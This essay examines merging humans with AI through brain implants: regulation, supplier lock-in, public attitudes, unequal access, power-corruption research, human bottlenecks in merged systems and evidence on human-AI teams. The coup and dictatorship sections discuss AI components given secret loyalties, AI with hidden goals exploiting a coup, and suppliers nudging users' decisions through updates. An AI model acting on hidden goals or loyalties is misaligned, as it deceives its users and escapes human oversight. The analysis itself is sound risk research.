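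The American and Chinese militaries are reportedly considering interfaces that would let soldiers communicate silently and make decisions faster, according to Erler and Müller. They also mention controlling drone swarms and using brain stimulation to suppress pain and fear. Soldiers are expected to obey orders, so they could face pressure to accept a risky device. Erler and Müller think pressure to have invasive implants is less likely in civilian jobs, at least for now. A military merge would also let a government choose who uses the AI component and what goals it has.

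National rules would affect where merging happened. China has named brain interfaces a "future industry" in its five-year plan, according to The Standard's *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device*. Its regulator issued principles for classifying them in June 2026 (Qi, 2026, *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*). China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026) describes plans for a nationwide hospital pilot by 2027. These measures concern medical devices, but they build up the surgical teams and factories that enhancement would need.

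Rules written for patients might not keep a device from healthy people for long. American doctors are generally allowed to use an approved device for purposes the FDA has not approved, so a healthy customer could get an implant approved for ALS before any regulator had considered enhancement. A surgeon who relied on Neuralink's robot would still need the company's cooperation. Customers could also travel to a country with looser rules, as Kennedy did when he went to Belize.

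### Plans to implant healthy people

Musk told Urban in 2017 that a device usable by people with no disability was about eight to ten years away (2025 to 2027), depending on regulators and on how well it worked for patients. More than half of that period has passed, and Neuralink's PRIME trial still excludes healthy volunteers. In 2025 Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, predicted that an otherwise healthy person would receive one of its implants in about three or four years (2028 or 2029).

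Other accounts give no date. Contrary Research expects Neuralink to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the device has proved consistently safe in patients. OpenAI wrote in January that brain interfaces would let "anyone" interact with AI. Seo's forecast is the most definite, but Musk's earlier one is a reason to treat it cautiously. Both forecasts are also about a healthy person receiving some kind of implant, and the first such implant might only let its user control a computer.

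### Who would hold the AI component

Whoever merges first will probably be joined to an AI that somebody else owns. Merge Labs raised about $250 million in January 2026, and OpenAI was reportedly the largest investor (Bowden, 2026, *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*). OpenAI will also work with Merge Labs on AI models for its research. Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs, though OpenAI says he did so "in a personal capacity". Similarly, Musk controls both Neuralink and the company that makes Grok.

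Users would find it hard to switch suppliers. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink trained an AI on 50,000 hours of brain signals, which made calibration several times faster. One person recording for eight hours a day would need about 17 years to collect that much. Every new customer benefits from earlier customers' data, but the company holds that data, so a user who left would lose the benefit.

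Updates would give the supplier its strongest hold over users. An AI component has to keep improving or it will fall behind unmerged AI systems, so its user has to accept new versions. Each version could rank plans slightly differently. Suppose a million users each make one close, important decision a week, and an update shifts one in every hundred of those decisions towards the supplier's interests. The supplier would gain 10,000 favourable decisions a week, but each user would be affected only about once every two years and would be unlikely to notice.

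Erler and Müller raise a milder form of this concern about AI advisers, which a company might program to nudge users towards its own interests or those of its business partners. They suggest certification, and devices that always justify their recommendations in detail. Certification would help if inspectors examined every update, not just the version first sold. Justifications would help less, because an AI component that had learned to favour its supplier could also give a persuasive reason for each choice.

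A supplier can harm its users by withdrawing support. Second Sight, which made an earlier retinal implant, ran short of money and laid off most of its staff in 2020. More than 350 people around the world had its devices, which provided a limited form of artificial sight, and they could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. Someone who relied on an AI component for memory and planning would lose much more, so a supplier could get a great deal from its users merely by threatening to end support.

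Musk's argument for spreading merged AI among billions of people relies on those people acting independently. They would be less independent if two or three companies supplied and updated all the AI components. A single company could then influence hundreds of millions of merged people at once, and a mistake in one update could affect them all.

Suppliers would lose much of their power if users ran AI models on their own hardware and decided for themselves when to update, especially if outsiders could inspect the models. But most users would still need somebody to produce better versions, and few could check what had changed. Competition would also help if people could switch suppliers without another operation or years of retraining, but none of the companies has promised this.

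### Who wants an implant, and who people think should have one

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a brain implant that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 20% said they would definitely or probably want one, and 78% said they would not. For society as a whole, 56% thought widespread use would be a bad idea and 13% thought it would be a good one. Medical uses were much more popular, with 77% in favour of implants to help paralysed people move and 64% in favour of implants to treat age-related mental decline.

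In an earlier Pew survey of 4,726 American adults, conducted in 2016, 32% wanted a chip to improve their concentration and information processing, and 66% did not. In the same survey, 73% expected such chips to increase inequality because only the wealthy would be able to get them at first. The two surveys described the chips differently, so the fall from 32% to 20% may not reflect a real change in opinion. Both surveys preceded Arbaugh's operation, and people may answer differently now that they can watch someone play chess with an implant.

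Public reluctance would do little to prevent an early start. A fifth of American adults is about 50 million people, thousands of times more than the first companies could serve. If most people refused on principle, the minority who accepted would face less competition for places and could keep their advantage for longer. People might then accept an implant they disliked because their rivals at work had one. In the 2021 survey, 60% expected people to feel pressure to get a chip if chips became common.

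### Whether access would spread in time

The usual reply to the worry that only a privileged few would be merged is that prices fall. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later. Mobile phones began as luxuries for executives and reached most of the world within a few decades. The AI component is software, which costs little to copy. A company that had spent billions developing a brain interface would also have a strong incentive to sell it to as many people as possible.

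Devices that require surgery have spread more slowly than phones. The best comparison for AI implants may be the cochlear implant, which sends sound signals to the auditory nerve. The FDA approved the first one in 1984, and the worldwide total reached about a million only around 2022, although several hundred million people have disabling hearing loss. Price was one obstacle, but patients also needed surgeons, hearing tests and months of practice.

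Neuralink's own target allows a rough estimate for a merge. Suppose it reaches 20,000 operations in 2031 and doubles the number every year after that. The total after *n* years is

20,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which passes one billion in the sixteenth year, 2046. In that year alone, surgeons and their robots would have to perform about 650 million implantations, roughly twice the number of major operations of every kind that the world's hospitals carried out in 2012. Even this very fast spread would leave the first users about 15 years ahead of many others. An interface that needed no surgery could spread much faster, which is the best reason to think that Merge Labs' approach would be fairer than Neuralink's.

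At the recent pace of AI progress, people who merged fifteen years before others could gain a large advantage. But if the AI component ran in the cloud, someone who merged in 2046 could use the same AI on the first day as someone who had merged in 2031. The gap in ability might then close almost at once, except for any skill the early users had gained through practice.

The gap in wealth and position would not close so easily. Suppose an early user's investments grow by 30% a year and other people's by 5%. After 15 years, each dollar the early user invested has become about $51, and each dollar the others invested has become about $2.08. If the others merge then, they get equally good advice but have only about a twenty-fifth as much money for each dollar invested. Early users could also have founded the leading companies and helped write the rules on who may have an implant.

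Governments could shorten the lead by taxing these gains, paying for implants or holding back the first powerful devices until many people could get them at once. Holding devices back would conflict with Musk's wish to merge quickly. It would also require countries to trust one another not to start early, and any country that feared a rival's merged soldiers would be tempted to go first.

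## Whether the first merged people could be trusted with their power

If one company or country goes first, a few hundred merged people could gain a large lead in ability over everyone else. Ordinary leaders can be selfish or cruel too, but most limits on the damage they do depend on their needing other people.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Merged leaders might not have to ask so many people. If a plot needs *n* helpers, and each has an independent chance *q* of refusing or raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is

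(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each helper has a 1% chance of refusing (*q* = 1%) and one refusal stops the plot, a plot that needs 1,000 helpers has about a 0.004% chance of success. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 helpers, the chance is about 82%. These figures assume that each helper decides independently. Real soldiers watch what other soldiers do, but a plot with fewer helpers still gives fewer people the chance to stop it.

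Merged people would also be hard to outwit. Journalists and rival politicians can often work out what an ordinary leader is planning, but they might not detect a plan made by someone who had predicted what they would do.

They might then use their lead to extend it. Suppose the first version of the device takes 12 months to design, and each version lets its users design the next one 1.5 times as fast. They would finish five versions in about 31 months, while designers without the device would need 60. Surgery, factories and medical trials would not speed up as much as thinking does, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

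### Leaders who received power at random

When powerful people behave badly, it is hard to tell whether power made them worse or whether they sought it because of what they were already like. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, separated these explanations by assigning power at random.

Their first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money with followers in the same room, who had no say. In the simplest version, a leader with one follower could leave the payments alone, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 extra points and cost the followers 180 in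 total. The researchers estimated how likely leaders were to choose an option that enriched them and left the group poorer:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Power clearly changed what leaders did, but it may not have changed their characters. A leader with three followers could take the same 50 points while each follower lost only 20, which may have felt less unkind. The fourth option offered a much bigger prize. Someone who feels too guilty to cheat others for less than 100 points will turn down 50 and accept 150 without having become a worse person. Merged people could face far greater temptations than anyone has before, so a lifetime of decent behaviour at ordinary stakes would be limited evidence of how they would act.

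The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. Of these leaders, 72 received two more followers after the fifth decision and the extra selfish option after the tenth. The others kept one follower and three options.

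Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 81% of those who had gained power chose it at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of those with little power. Bendahan and colleagues also measured honesty with a personality questionnaire. Honest leaders took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. Power affected leaders with high testosterone most, though it also made those with low testosterone more selfish.

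The leaders in the experiment were students playing for modest sums, and they gained control over money, not greater intelligence. Their followers could not complain or retaliate, so the experiment is a poor model of most real leadership, but a better one of a merged group that nobody else could catch or punish.

Mead (2018) points out that not everyone abuses power. In the comparison, 13 of the 67 powerful leaders never broke their own rule. Power may even make some people more generous. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports this effect in a study of behaviour that doesn't raise a person's status.

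### The claim that wealth makes people unethical

A better-known claim is that rich people behave worse than poor ones. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported, among other findings, that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the work and one with mixed results. One of the failures, *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* (2023), repeated both of Piff's field studies with preregistered methods and found no sign that people of higher status behaved worse.

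The wider evidence points slightly the other way. The meta-analysis *Social class and prosociality* (2025) pooled the results of 471 studies with 2.34 million participants and found that people from higher social classes were slightly more helpful and generous, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), whose psychologists led the work.

Class is not the same as power, since a rich driver has no authority over a pedestrian. Bendahan and colleagues cited Piff's result as one reason to expect power to corrupt. That part of the case for their hypothesis is now weaker, although their own data do not depend on Piff's result. The evidence supports the worry that people who can take more from others without consequences often do, but it does not show that everyone at the top of society becomes worse.

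### People who go looking for power

Outside the laboratory, people don't get power at random. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are most concerned about people who manipulate others, overestimate their own importance, feel little guilt or enjoy other people's suffering. Such people often want power badly, and some of these traits may help them get it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had several of these traits.

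It is harder to show how much harm their personalities caused. Political instability and extreme ideologies also contributed, and historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders whose rule ended in disaster. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge both problems, but they point to autocrats who used their power comparatively well, such as Marcus Aurelius and Juan Carlos I of Spain, as evidence that a ruler's character can matter when little else limits what the ruler does.

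They argue that anyone creating the first uploaded people should screen the candidates very carefully, because those people could shape everything that followed. The same reasoning applies to the first merged people, and the volunteers most willing to risk the surgery may be the ones who most want power.

### How a small group could take over

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could help a few people seize a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people relied on. A few people might also have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

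Merging could make it easier to seize power. The first merged people would have abilities nobody else had. A merged president could plan a takeover without writing emails that an aide might leak, and could use AI to do the work of ministry staff who might object. If an engineer built a secret loyalty into the AI components of a country's generals, the generals might help with a coup while believing the idea was their own.

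Davidson and colleagues recommend making AI systems refuse to help with coups, whoever asks, and checking them for secret loyalties. This would be a valuable safeguard, but it conflicts with Musk's idea of merging. An AI component that simply acts on its user's will would help a user who wants to seize power. If it can refuse, it has a goal of its own, and somebody has to make sure that goal is good.

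An attempted coup could also give an AI with hidden goals its best opportunity to pursue them. The plotters would have to trust it with jobs that people would otherwise do, and those people would no longer be able to stop either the plotters or the AI.

### A dictatorship that nobody could overthrow

Dictators who have seized power still have to worry about uprisings, disloyal officials and citizens who envy life abroad. Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argued that brain interfaces could remove these worries and make totalitarian rule permanent.

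Rafferty (2021), a later version of the argument, explains how a state could use brain devices to protect its rule. Devices that read the brain could expose officials who hid their doubts. Devices that stimulate it could punish disloyal thoughts with pain, or make citizens feel affection for the ruler and prevent them from feeling anger. The state could put implants in captured rebels and have them lead it to their friends. It could deter invaders with nuclear weapons, so it would not have to conquer the world to be safe.

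Rafferty's main point concerns what happens over centuries. At present democracies sometimes become dictatorships, and dictatorships sometimes become democracies. If *h* is the yearly chance that a free country falls and *r* is the yearly chance that an unfree one recovers, the share of countries that are free will tend towards

*r* / (*h* + *r*)

With *h* at 1% and *r* at 2%, two thirds of countries would be free in the long run. If brain interfaces cut *r* to 0.1%, the share would fall to about 9%, and if they cut it to zero, every country would eventually become a dictatorship and stay one. So even imperfect devices could do great damage. But if free countries became equally good at protecting themselves and cut *h* to 0.1%, half of all countries would be free.

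Today's implants cannot do what Rafferty describes, because they cannot reliably identify disloyal thoughts and their stimulation is far too coarse to create loyalty to a chosen person. Inflicting pain would take less precision, but a dictator would still have to force surgery on millions of people. The dictator would also depend on the people who ran the system, and implanting them too would leave open who controlled their devices. Even then, the dictator would eventually die, though Althaus and Baumann consider a worse case in which a dictator uses uploading to avoid death.

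Rafferty discusses several defences and trusts none of them completely. Countries could ban non-medical implants, but governments often suspend such protections in a crisis. Companies could offer good non-surgical devices that only read the brain, but these might make people want more powerful ones. Export controls would be difficult because the technology needs no rare material comparable to enriched uranium. Rebels might disable implants with a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse, but that could also harm patients who depend on their implants.

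### Choosing a group to trust

Some people might accept these dangers if the first augmented people had a good purpose. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading a team of researchers to work on AI safety and running them much faster than everyone else. If nobody else could catch up in time, the team would have less reason to cut corners. But it might gain tremendous power, so its members would have to be "extremely reliable and trustworthy".

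If the team ran 100 times faster than the outside world, it would live through a century in one calendar year. Even if supervisors met with the team every week, its members would experience almost two years of working alone between meetings. By the end, the researchers might understand AI far better than anyone outside, and everyone else would be relying on them to share what they knew and give up their advantage.

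Sotala and Yampolskiy also observe that societies have long tried to instil chosen values in people and still have no reliable method. The successes often depend on rewards and the threat of punishment. A group that no longer needed the rewards or feared the punishment would have to behave well without either.

### Safeguards and how they could fail

The most obvious safeguard is to screen people before augmenting them. Suppose 1% of applicants are dangerously malevolent, and a test detects 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the others. If the organisers draw 100 people at random from those who pass, the group has about a 10% chance of including at least one dangerous person, compared with 63% without the test. But if the prospect of power raises the malevolent share of applicants to 5%, and half of them fool the test, the chance rises to about 93%.

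A test may be easy to fool. Althaus and Baumann note that clever people can lie in interviews and questionnaires, and may have charmed the former colleagues who vouch for them. Brain scans might be harder to fake, but researchers would probably develop them by studying diagnosed psychopaths, who are often impulsive, while the most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid a diagnosis. A government could also misuse the tests by declaring its opponents psychopaths. Even a perfect test would only measure people as they were before they gained power, and in Bendahan's experiment, honesty did not protect leaders from being corrupted by power.

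Making the augmentation reversible would give people a chance to correct a mistake. But someone would have to be able to switch it off, and an augmented person who wanted to keep their abilities would have a strong reason to prevent that. It would be safer to make the abilities expire unless outsiders renewed them. From 1689 the English Parliament kept control of the army in a similar way, with laws that lapsed unless it renewed them, usually every year. But an augmented person might persuade the outsiders to renew the abilities, or find a way to remove the time limit before it ran out. Losing the abilities also wouldn't take away any money, weapons or allies the person had gained with them.

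If several rival groups were augmented at once, each would have someone who could understand the others' plans. This could work well while the groups stayed roughly equal and distrusted one another. But they might instead agree to share power among themselves. A few intelligent groups could find it easier to make a deal than to keep competing, as the higher scorers did in Proto and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary people would have no say in that deal. If the groups kept competing, they might take risks with their devices to avoid falling behind, or go to war.

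Outside auditors could examine what augmented people did and, if the device had read access, what they were thinking. Auditors of ordinary intelligence could still check simple things, such as whether a group had secretly moved money or bought laboratory equipment. They would struggle to judge a complicated plan, and if they used a powerful AI or another augmented person to explain it, they would have to trust that helper instead. Giving auditors constant access to people's thoughts would also be dangerous. Rafferty fears a state having this access, and a government that took over the audit would already be monitoring the leaders' thoughts.

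Wide access, which Musk favours, would do the most to prevent one small group from dominating everyone else. But it would come too late if the first group used its lead to stop others from catching up. It would also give dangerous abilities to many more people, some of them malevolent. And if the devices could write to the brain, a whole population would already have the equipment needed for Rafferty's dictatorship, so a dictator would not have to force surgery on anyone.

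Some of these measures would work better together. Several groups could audit one another, with each losing its abilities unless the others agreed to renew them. That would make it harder for one bad person to take over, but would do little if the groups cooperated against everyone else. The most reliable protection is probably a limit on how fast and how far people may modify themselves, like the one Helm-Burger proposes, though it would give up the rapid gains that merging was meant to bring.

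### A flawed human or an alien machine

Someone who favours merging could accept all of this and still prefer the risk, because a flawed human may seem clearly better than an AI with alien goals if one of them is going to rule. Even a selfish human ruler would probably have friends, enjoy music and want other people to exist. The AI might care about none of these things and destroy humanity merely because it had another use for the planet.

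For most humans this is probably right, but the worst humans could be worse than an indifferent machine. An AI that took over the planet for some other purpose would have no particular reason to make anyone suffer, whereas a sadist would. Althaus and Baumann warn that advanced technology could let a sadistic ruler cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, possibly without end.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the worst cases. Let a future under an indifferent AI that kills everyone count as 0, a future under a flawed but tolerable human as 50, and a future under a powerful sadist as −1,000. If *p* is the chance that the human ruler turns out to be a sadist, human rule is better on average when

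50(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* > 0

which means that *p* must be below about 4.8%. Other numbers would give a different threshold, and nobody knows the right ones. But few people are sadists, so a ruler picked at random might well meet this standard. A ruler who had fought to be among the first merged people, and then fought the others for control, is a less comfortable bet.

The comparison also assumes that a merged ruler would be a human ruler. If the AI component had its own goals and could steer the person or change what they wanted, the world might end up ruled by the alien machine, which would look human and have a human's legal right to govern.

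## How the human part limits a merged system

The first merged people could dominate everyone else only if merging made them powerful, which would depend partly on how well a human brain kept up with the AI joined to it. At first, the AI would probably be the weaker part. But as niplav points out, once AI surpasses people at most of the skills a task needs, the person limits the system. A merged person would then gain speed by handing decisions to the AI, but making those decisions is how the person controls it.

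### The part of the work that AI cannot speed up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job achieves little if the rest takes as long as before. Engineers now call this Amdahl's law. To apply it to a merge, let *h* be the share of the work that needs the person, and suppose the AI does the rest *s* times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

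1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose an architect has a project that would take her 100 hours without AI. Ten of those hours need her judgement, so *h* = 0.1. If her AI component does the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, that part takes 54 minutes and the whole project takes 10.9 hours. The merged system is about 9 times faster than she was alone. A brain interface that doubled her own speed would make it about 17 times faster.

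| Speed of the AI | Merged, person at normal speed | Merged, person twice as fast | AI with no person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 5.9 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 hours | 5.1 hours | 6 minutes |

With the faster interface, making the AI ten times faster saves her less than an hour. However good the AI becomes, her part still takes five hours, so the total speed-up stays below 20 times. An AI that didn't need a person would get the full benefit of each improvement.

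Musk expects a link to be thousands of times faster, not twice as fast. That would almost eliminate the time the architect spends typing and reading, but she would still have to think. If she spends four of her ten hours exchanging information with the computer and six thinking, a perfect link cuts the project to 6.9 hours, which is about 14 times faster than working alone. For a much larger gain, the device would also have to speed up her thinking. Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer uploading to other kinds of enhancement partly because an uploaded mind could run on faster hardware, whereas the biological part of a brain would slow down everything connected to it.

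The person's share of the work might even grow. If AI systems think in more alien ways as they improve, which niplav expects, the architect will need longer to understand each new version's proposals, and *h* will rise.

### A shrinking share of the mind

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argues that merging with AI would be pointless because a computer could have far more processing power than a brain. The biological part of a hybrid would then be insignificant, and the whole would hardly differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil uses the same argument to estimate that a direct link would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

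Suppose a brain and its AI component contribute equally at first, and the AI's capacity doubles every year. The brain supplies about 0.1% of the total after 10 years and about 0.0001% after 20.

A small part of a system can still control a much larger part, as the brain's steering part does in Byrnes's account. De Garis's argument therefore does not show that a merged person would lose control, but whether the person kept control would depend on the AI component's goals.

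Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, describes the limit in terms of consent. Kitamura assumes that people genuinely consent to something only if their own brains do the thinking that settles the matter. Let Φ be the brain's capacity to process information. A machine can help with the thinking, but the brain has to handle everything that passes between them, so this flow cannot exceed Φ either. If *g* is the amount of genuine consent that a given brain and flow can support, then

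consent ≤ *g*(Φ, Φ)

and a more powerful machine does not raise the limit. In Kitamura's model, AI ability grows exponentially, so it eventually passes anything an interface can offer.

Kitamura's solution is to enlarge the biological part with brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. This would raise Φ, but each addition would increase the risk of changing who the person was. The model contains no experimental data, and its conclusion depends on a strict idea of consent. A patient can consent to an operation without following all the surgeon's reasoning if she has grounds to believe that the surgeon is trying to help her. A merged person would need similar grounds for trusting the AI component.

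### Why merged people would hand over more

If the architect wanted to work 100 times faster with an AI that was 1,000 times faster, the work that needed her would have to fall from ten hours to about 54 minutes. She would give up roughly nine tenths of the judgements she used to make. If rival architects did this and their buildings looked just as good, she might lose clients by refusing.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe similar pressure in finance and war. Trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, so nobody can approve each trade. The operators of some missile-defence systems have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect autonomous systems to take over in any field where the stakes are high, opponents compete and speed matters. If one side removes its human checks, the other may have to do the same.

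People may also stop checking an AI's advice even when nobody is hurrying them. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss APACHE, a program that advised doctors. As doctors come to trust a program like this, they may act on its recommendations automatically, and a doctor who disagrees may find it increasingly hard to say so. Similarly, officials often follow procedures to the letter because doing so protects them from blame. A merged manager who lost money by following her AI could blame it, but she would have to explain herself if she had overruled it.

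Bostrom imagined people handing over their decisions and also the skills needed to make them. *Technology will destroy human nature* quotes a passage in which he asks why he should know arithmetic if he can rent an arithmetic module whenever he has accounts to do, or be good with language if he can hire a professional module to put his thoughts into words. Each choice could be sensible, since the accounts and the writing would improve. But a person who had also handed over planning and judgement would have few abilities left for checking the modules.

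*Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, adds that artificial minds that outsourced much of their thinking would become less distinct from one another. People who merged with AI and rented the same modules could also become less distinct, and so less able to check one another.

People already delegate larger jobs to AI without any implant. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other computer work. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. More than a tenth of users also ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. This suggests that people hand over bigger tasks quickly once AI can do them. It is not evidence that competition forced anyone to delegate,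 because the agents may simply have improved.

### What people have added to machines

Some advocates hope that a person and an AI together will always outperform an AI alone. In an early test in 1998, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. This match ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

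People's skill at using chess programs still mattered. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, largely because they were better at deciding which positions to examine and when to trust each program.

Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and take days over a move, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. The human player's contribution seldom changes the result.

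Other tasks show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It compared scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination scored 0.46 higher than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

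Two tasks from one of these experiments help explain the difference. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. A team's accuracy is the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person corrects the AI's mistake, minus the share in which the person replaces its right answer with a wrong one. Corrections exceeded these new errors by 17 percentage points in the bird task but fell short of them by four in the review task.

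Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. Someone merged with an AI that was better at almost everything would nearly always be in this position, as the people judging hotel reviews were.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but experiments with newer kinds have had similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect experiments on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the two alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a random score from people with AI would beat a random score from the better of the two alone about 40% of the time. The results varied greatly between experiments,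 and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in a study of 92 doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions about patients' treatment than those who could not. But the doctors using GPT-4 did not score significantly differently from GPT-4 alone, and GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models.

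Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong. AI models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. They did no better than people who didn't use the models. Users often left out important details or failed to recognise the right answer when the model suggested it.

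Bean's result is some of the best evidence that a better interface would help, because the models could find the answer but it got lost in the conversation. A neural link might prevent some of those losses. That would bring the person's score closer to the AI's, but it would not show that the person had improved on what the AI could do alone.

Forecasting is another task in which AI helps people. In a 2025 paper, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported that access to an AI assistant made 991 people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than those of people with a weaker model that gave no predictions. Even an assistant designed to give overconfident advice helped. Because the comparison was with people who had less help, it doesn't show whether the people added anything to what a good AI forecaster could do alone.

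### How much AI research still needs people

The AI companies provide more recent evidence, because their researchers use the latest systems every day. In November OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

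Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. The figures also cover only work that researchers gave to agents, so they do not mean that AI does 46% of all research.

Even an AI agent with a high success rate can save less time than that rate suggests. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes her 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and she has to do the failed tasks herself, she spends an average of about two hours per task, so she works only about 1.5 times faster even if the agent finishes instantly. If it succeeds 90% of the time, she works almost five times faster and spends more than half of her remaining time checking. She will then be tempted to stop checking, although the remaining mistakes may be the hardest to notice.

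OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law implies. It also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of the overall effect. The Rundown AI reports that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. By Amdahl's law, AI would double the speed of research if it made half the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged. But METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and more computing power can also speed up research.

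People may be losing their advantage in ideas too. OpenAI's researchers examined ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans, but said that Codex had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

### When a slower system might be better

Defenders of merging can point to combinations of people and AI that do better than people alone. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest, whereas two radiologists normally read every scan. Results published in 2025 showed that this approach detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Full results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers appearing between screenings. The trial did not test AI alone, so it could not show whether the radiologists were still necessary,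 but *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI divided the work.

In principle, a person whose errors are independent of the AI's can always add something. If σₕ² and σₘ² are the variances of the person's and the machine's errors, and a designer weights their estimates correctly, the variance of the combined error is

σₕ²σₘ² / (σₕ² + σₘ²)

which is smaller than either. With variances of 4 and 1, the combination has a variance of 0.8, or 20% less than the machine alone. If the machine's variance falls to 0.1, the person reduces it by only about 2.4%. A human contribution that small could still be worth having in medicine, but a company might not wait hours for it.

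Another reply is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. If the architect spent ten hours making decisions and her AI worked for another ten at 100 times her speed, the AI would do about 1,000 hours of her other work, enough to design a whole district. She would then limit the system much less. But she used to spend ten hours on decisions for every 90 hours of other work, so each decision would now have to cover about 11 times as much, and she would know much less about what she was approving.

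The most important reply is that speed and accuracy are the wrong measures of what people contribute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". In its September report, OpenAI says that people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise accept that the comparison with people alone may be the right one when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or when an AI does not share human values. In their experiments, the researchers had already chosen the goal, so the scores could not measure the value of having a person supply it.

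People also give decisions legitimacy. A town council may take three weeks to decide where to build a road that software could plan in a second. Residents who dislike the route may still accept it because they elected the council and can vote it out.

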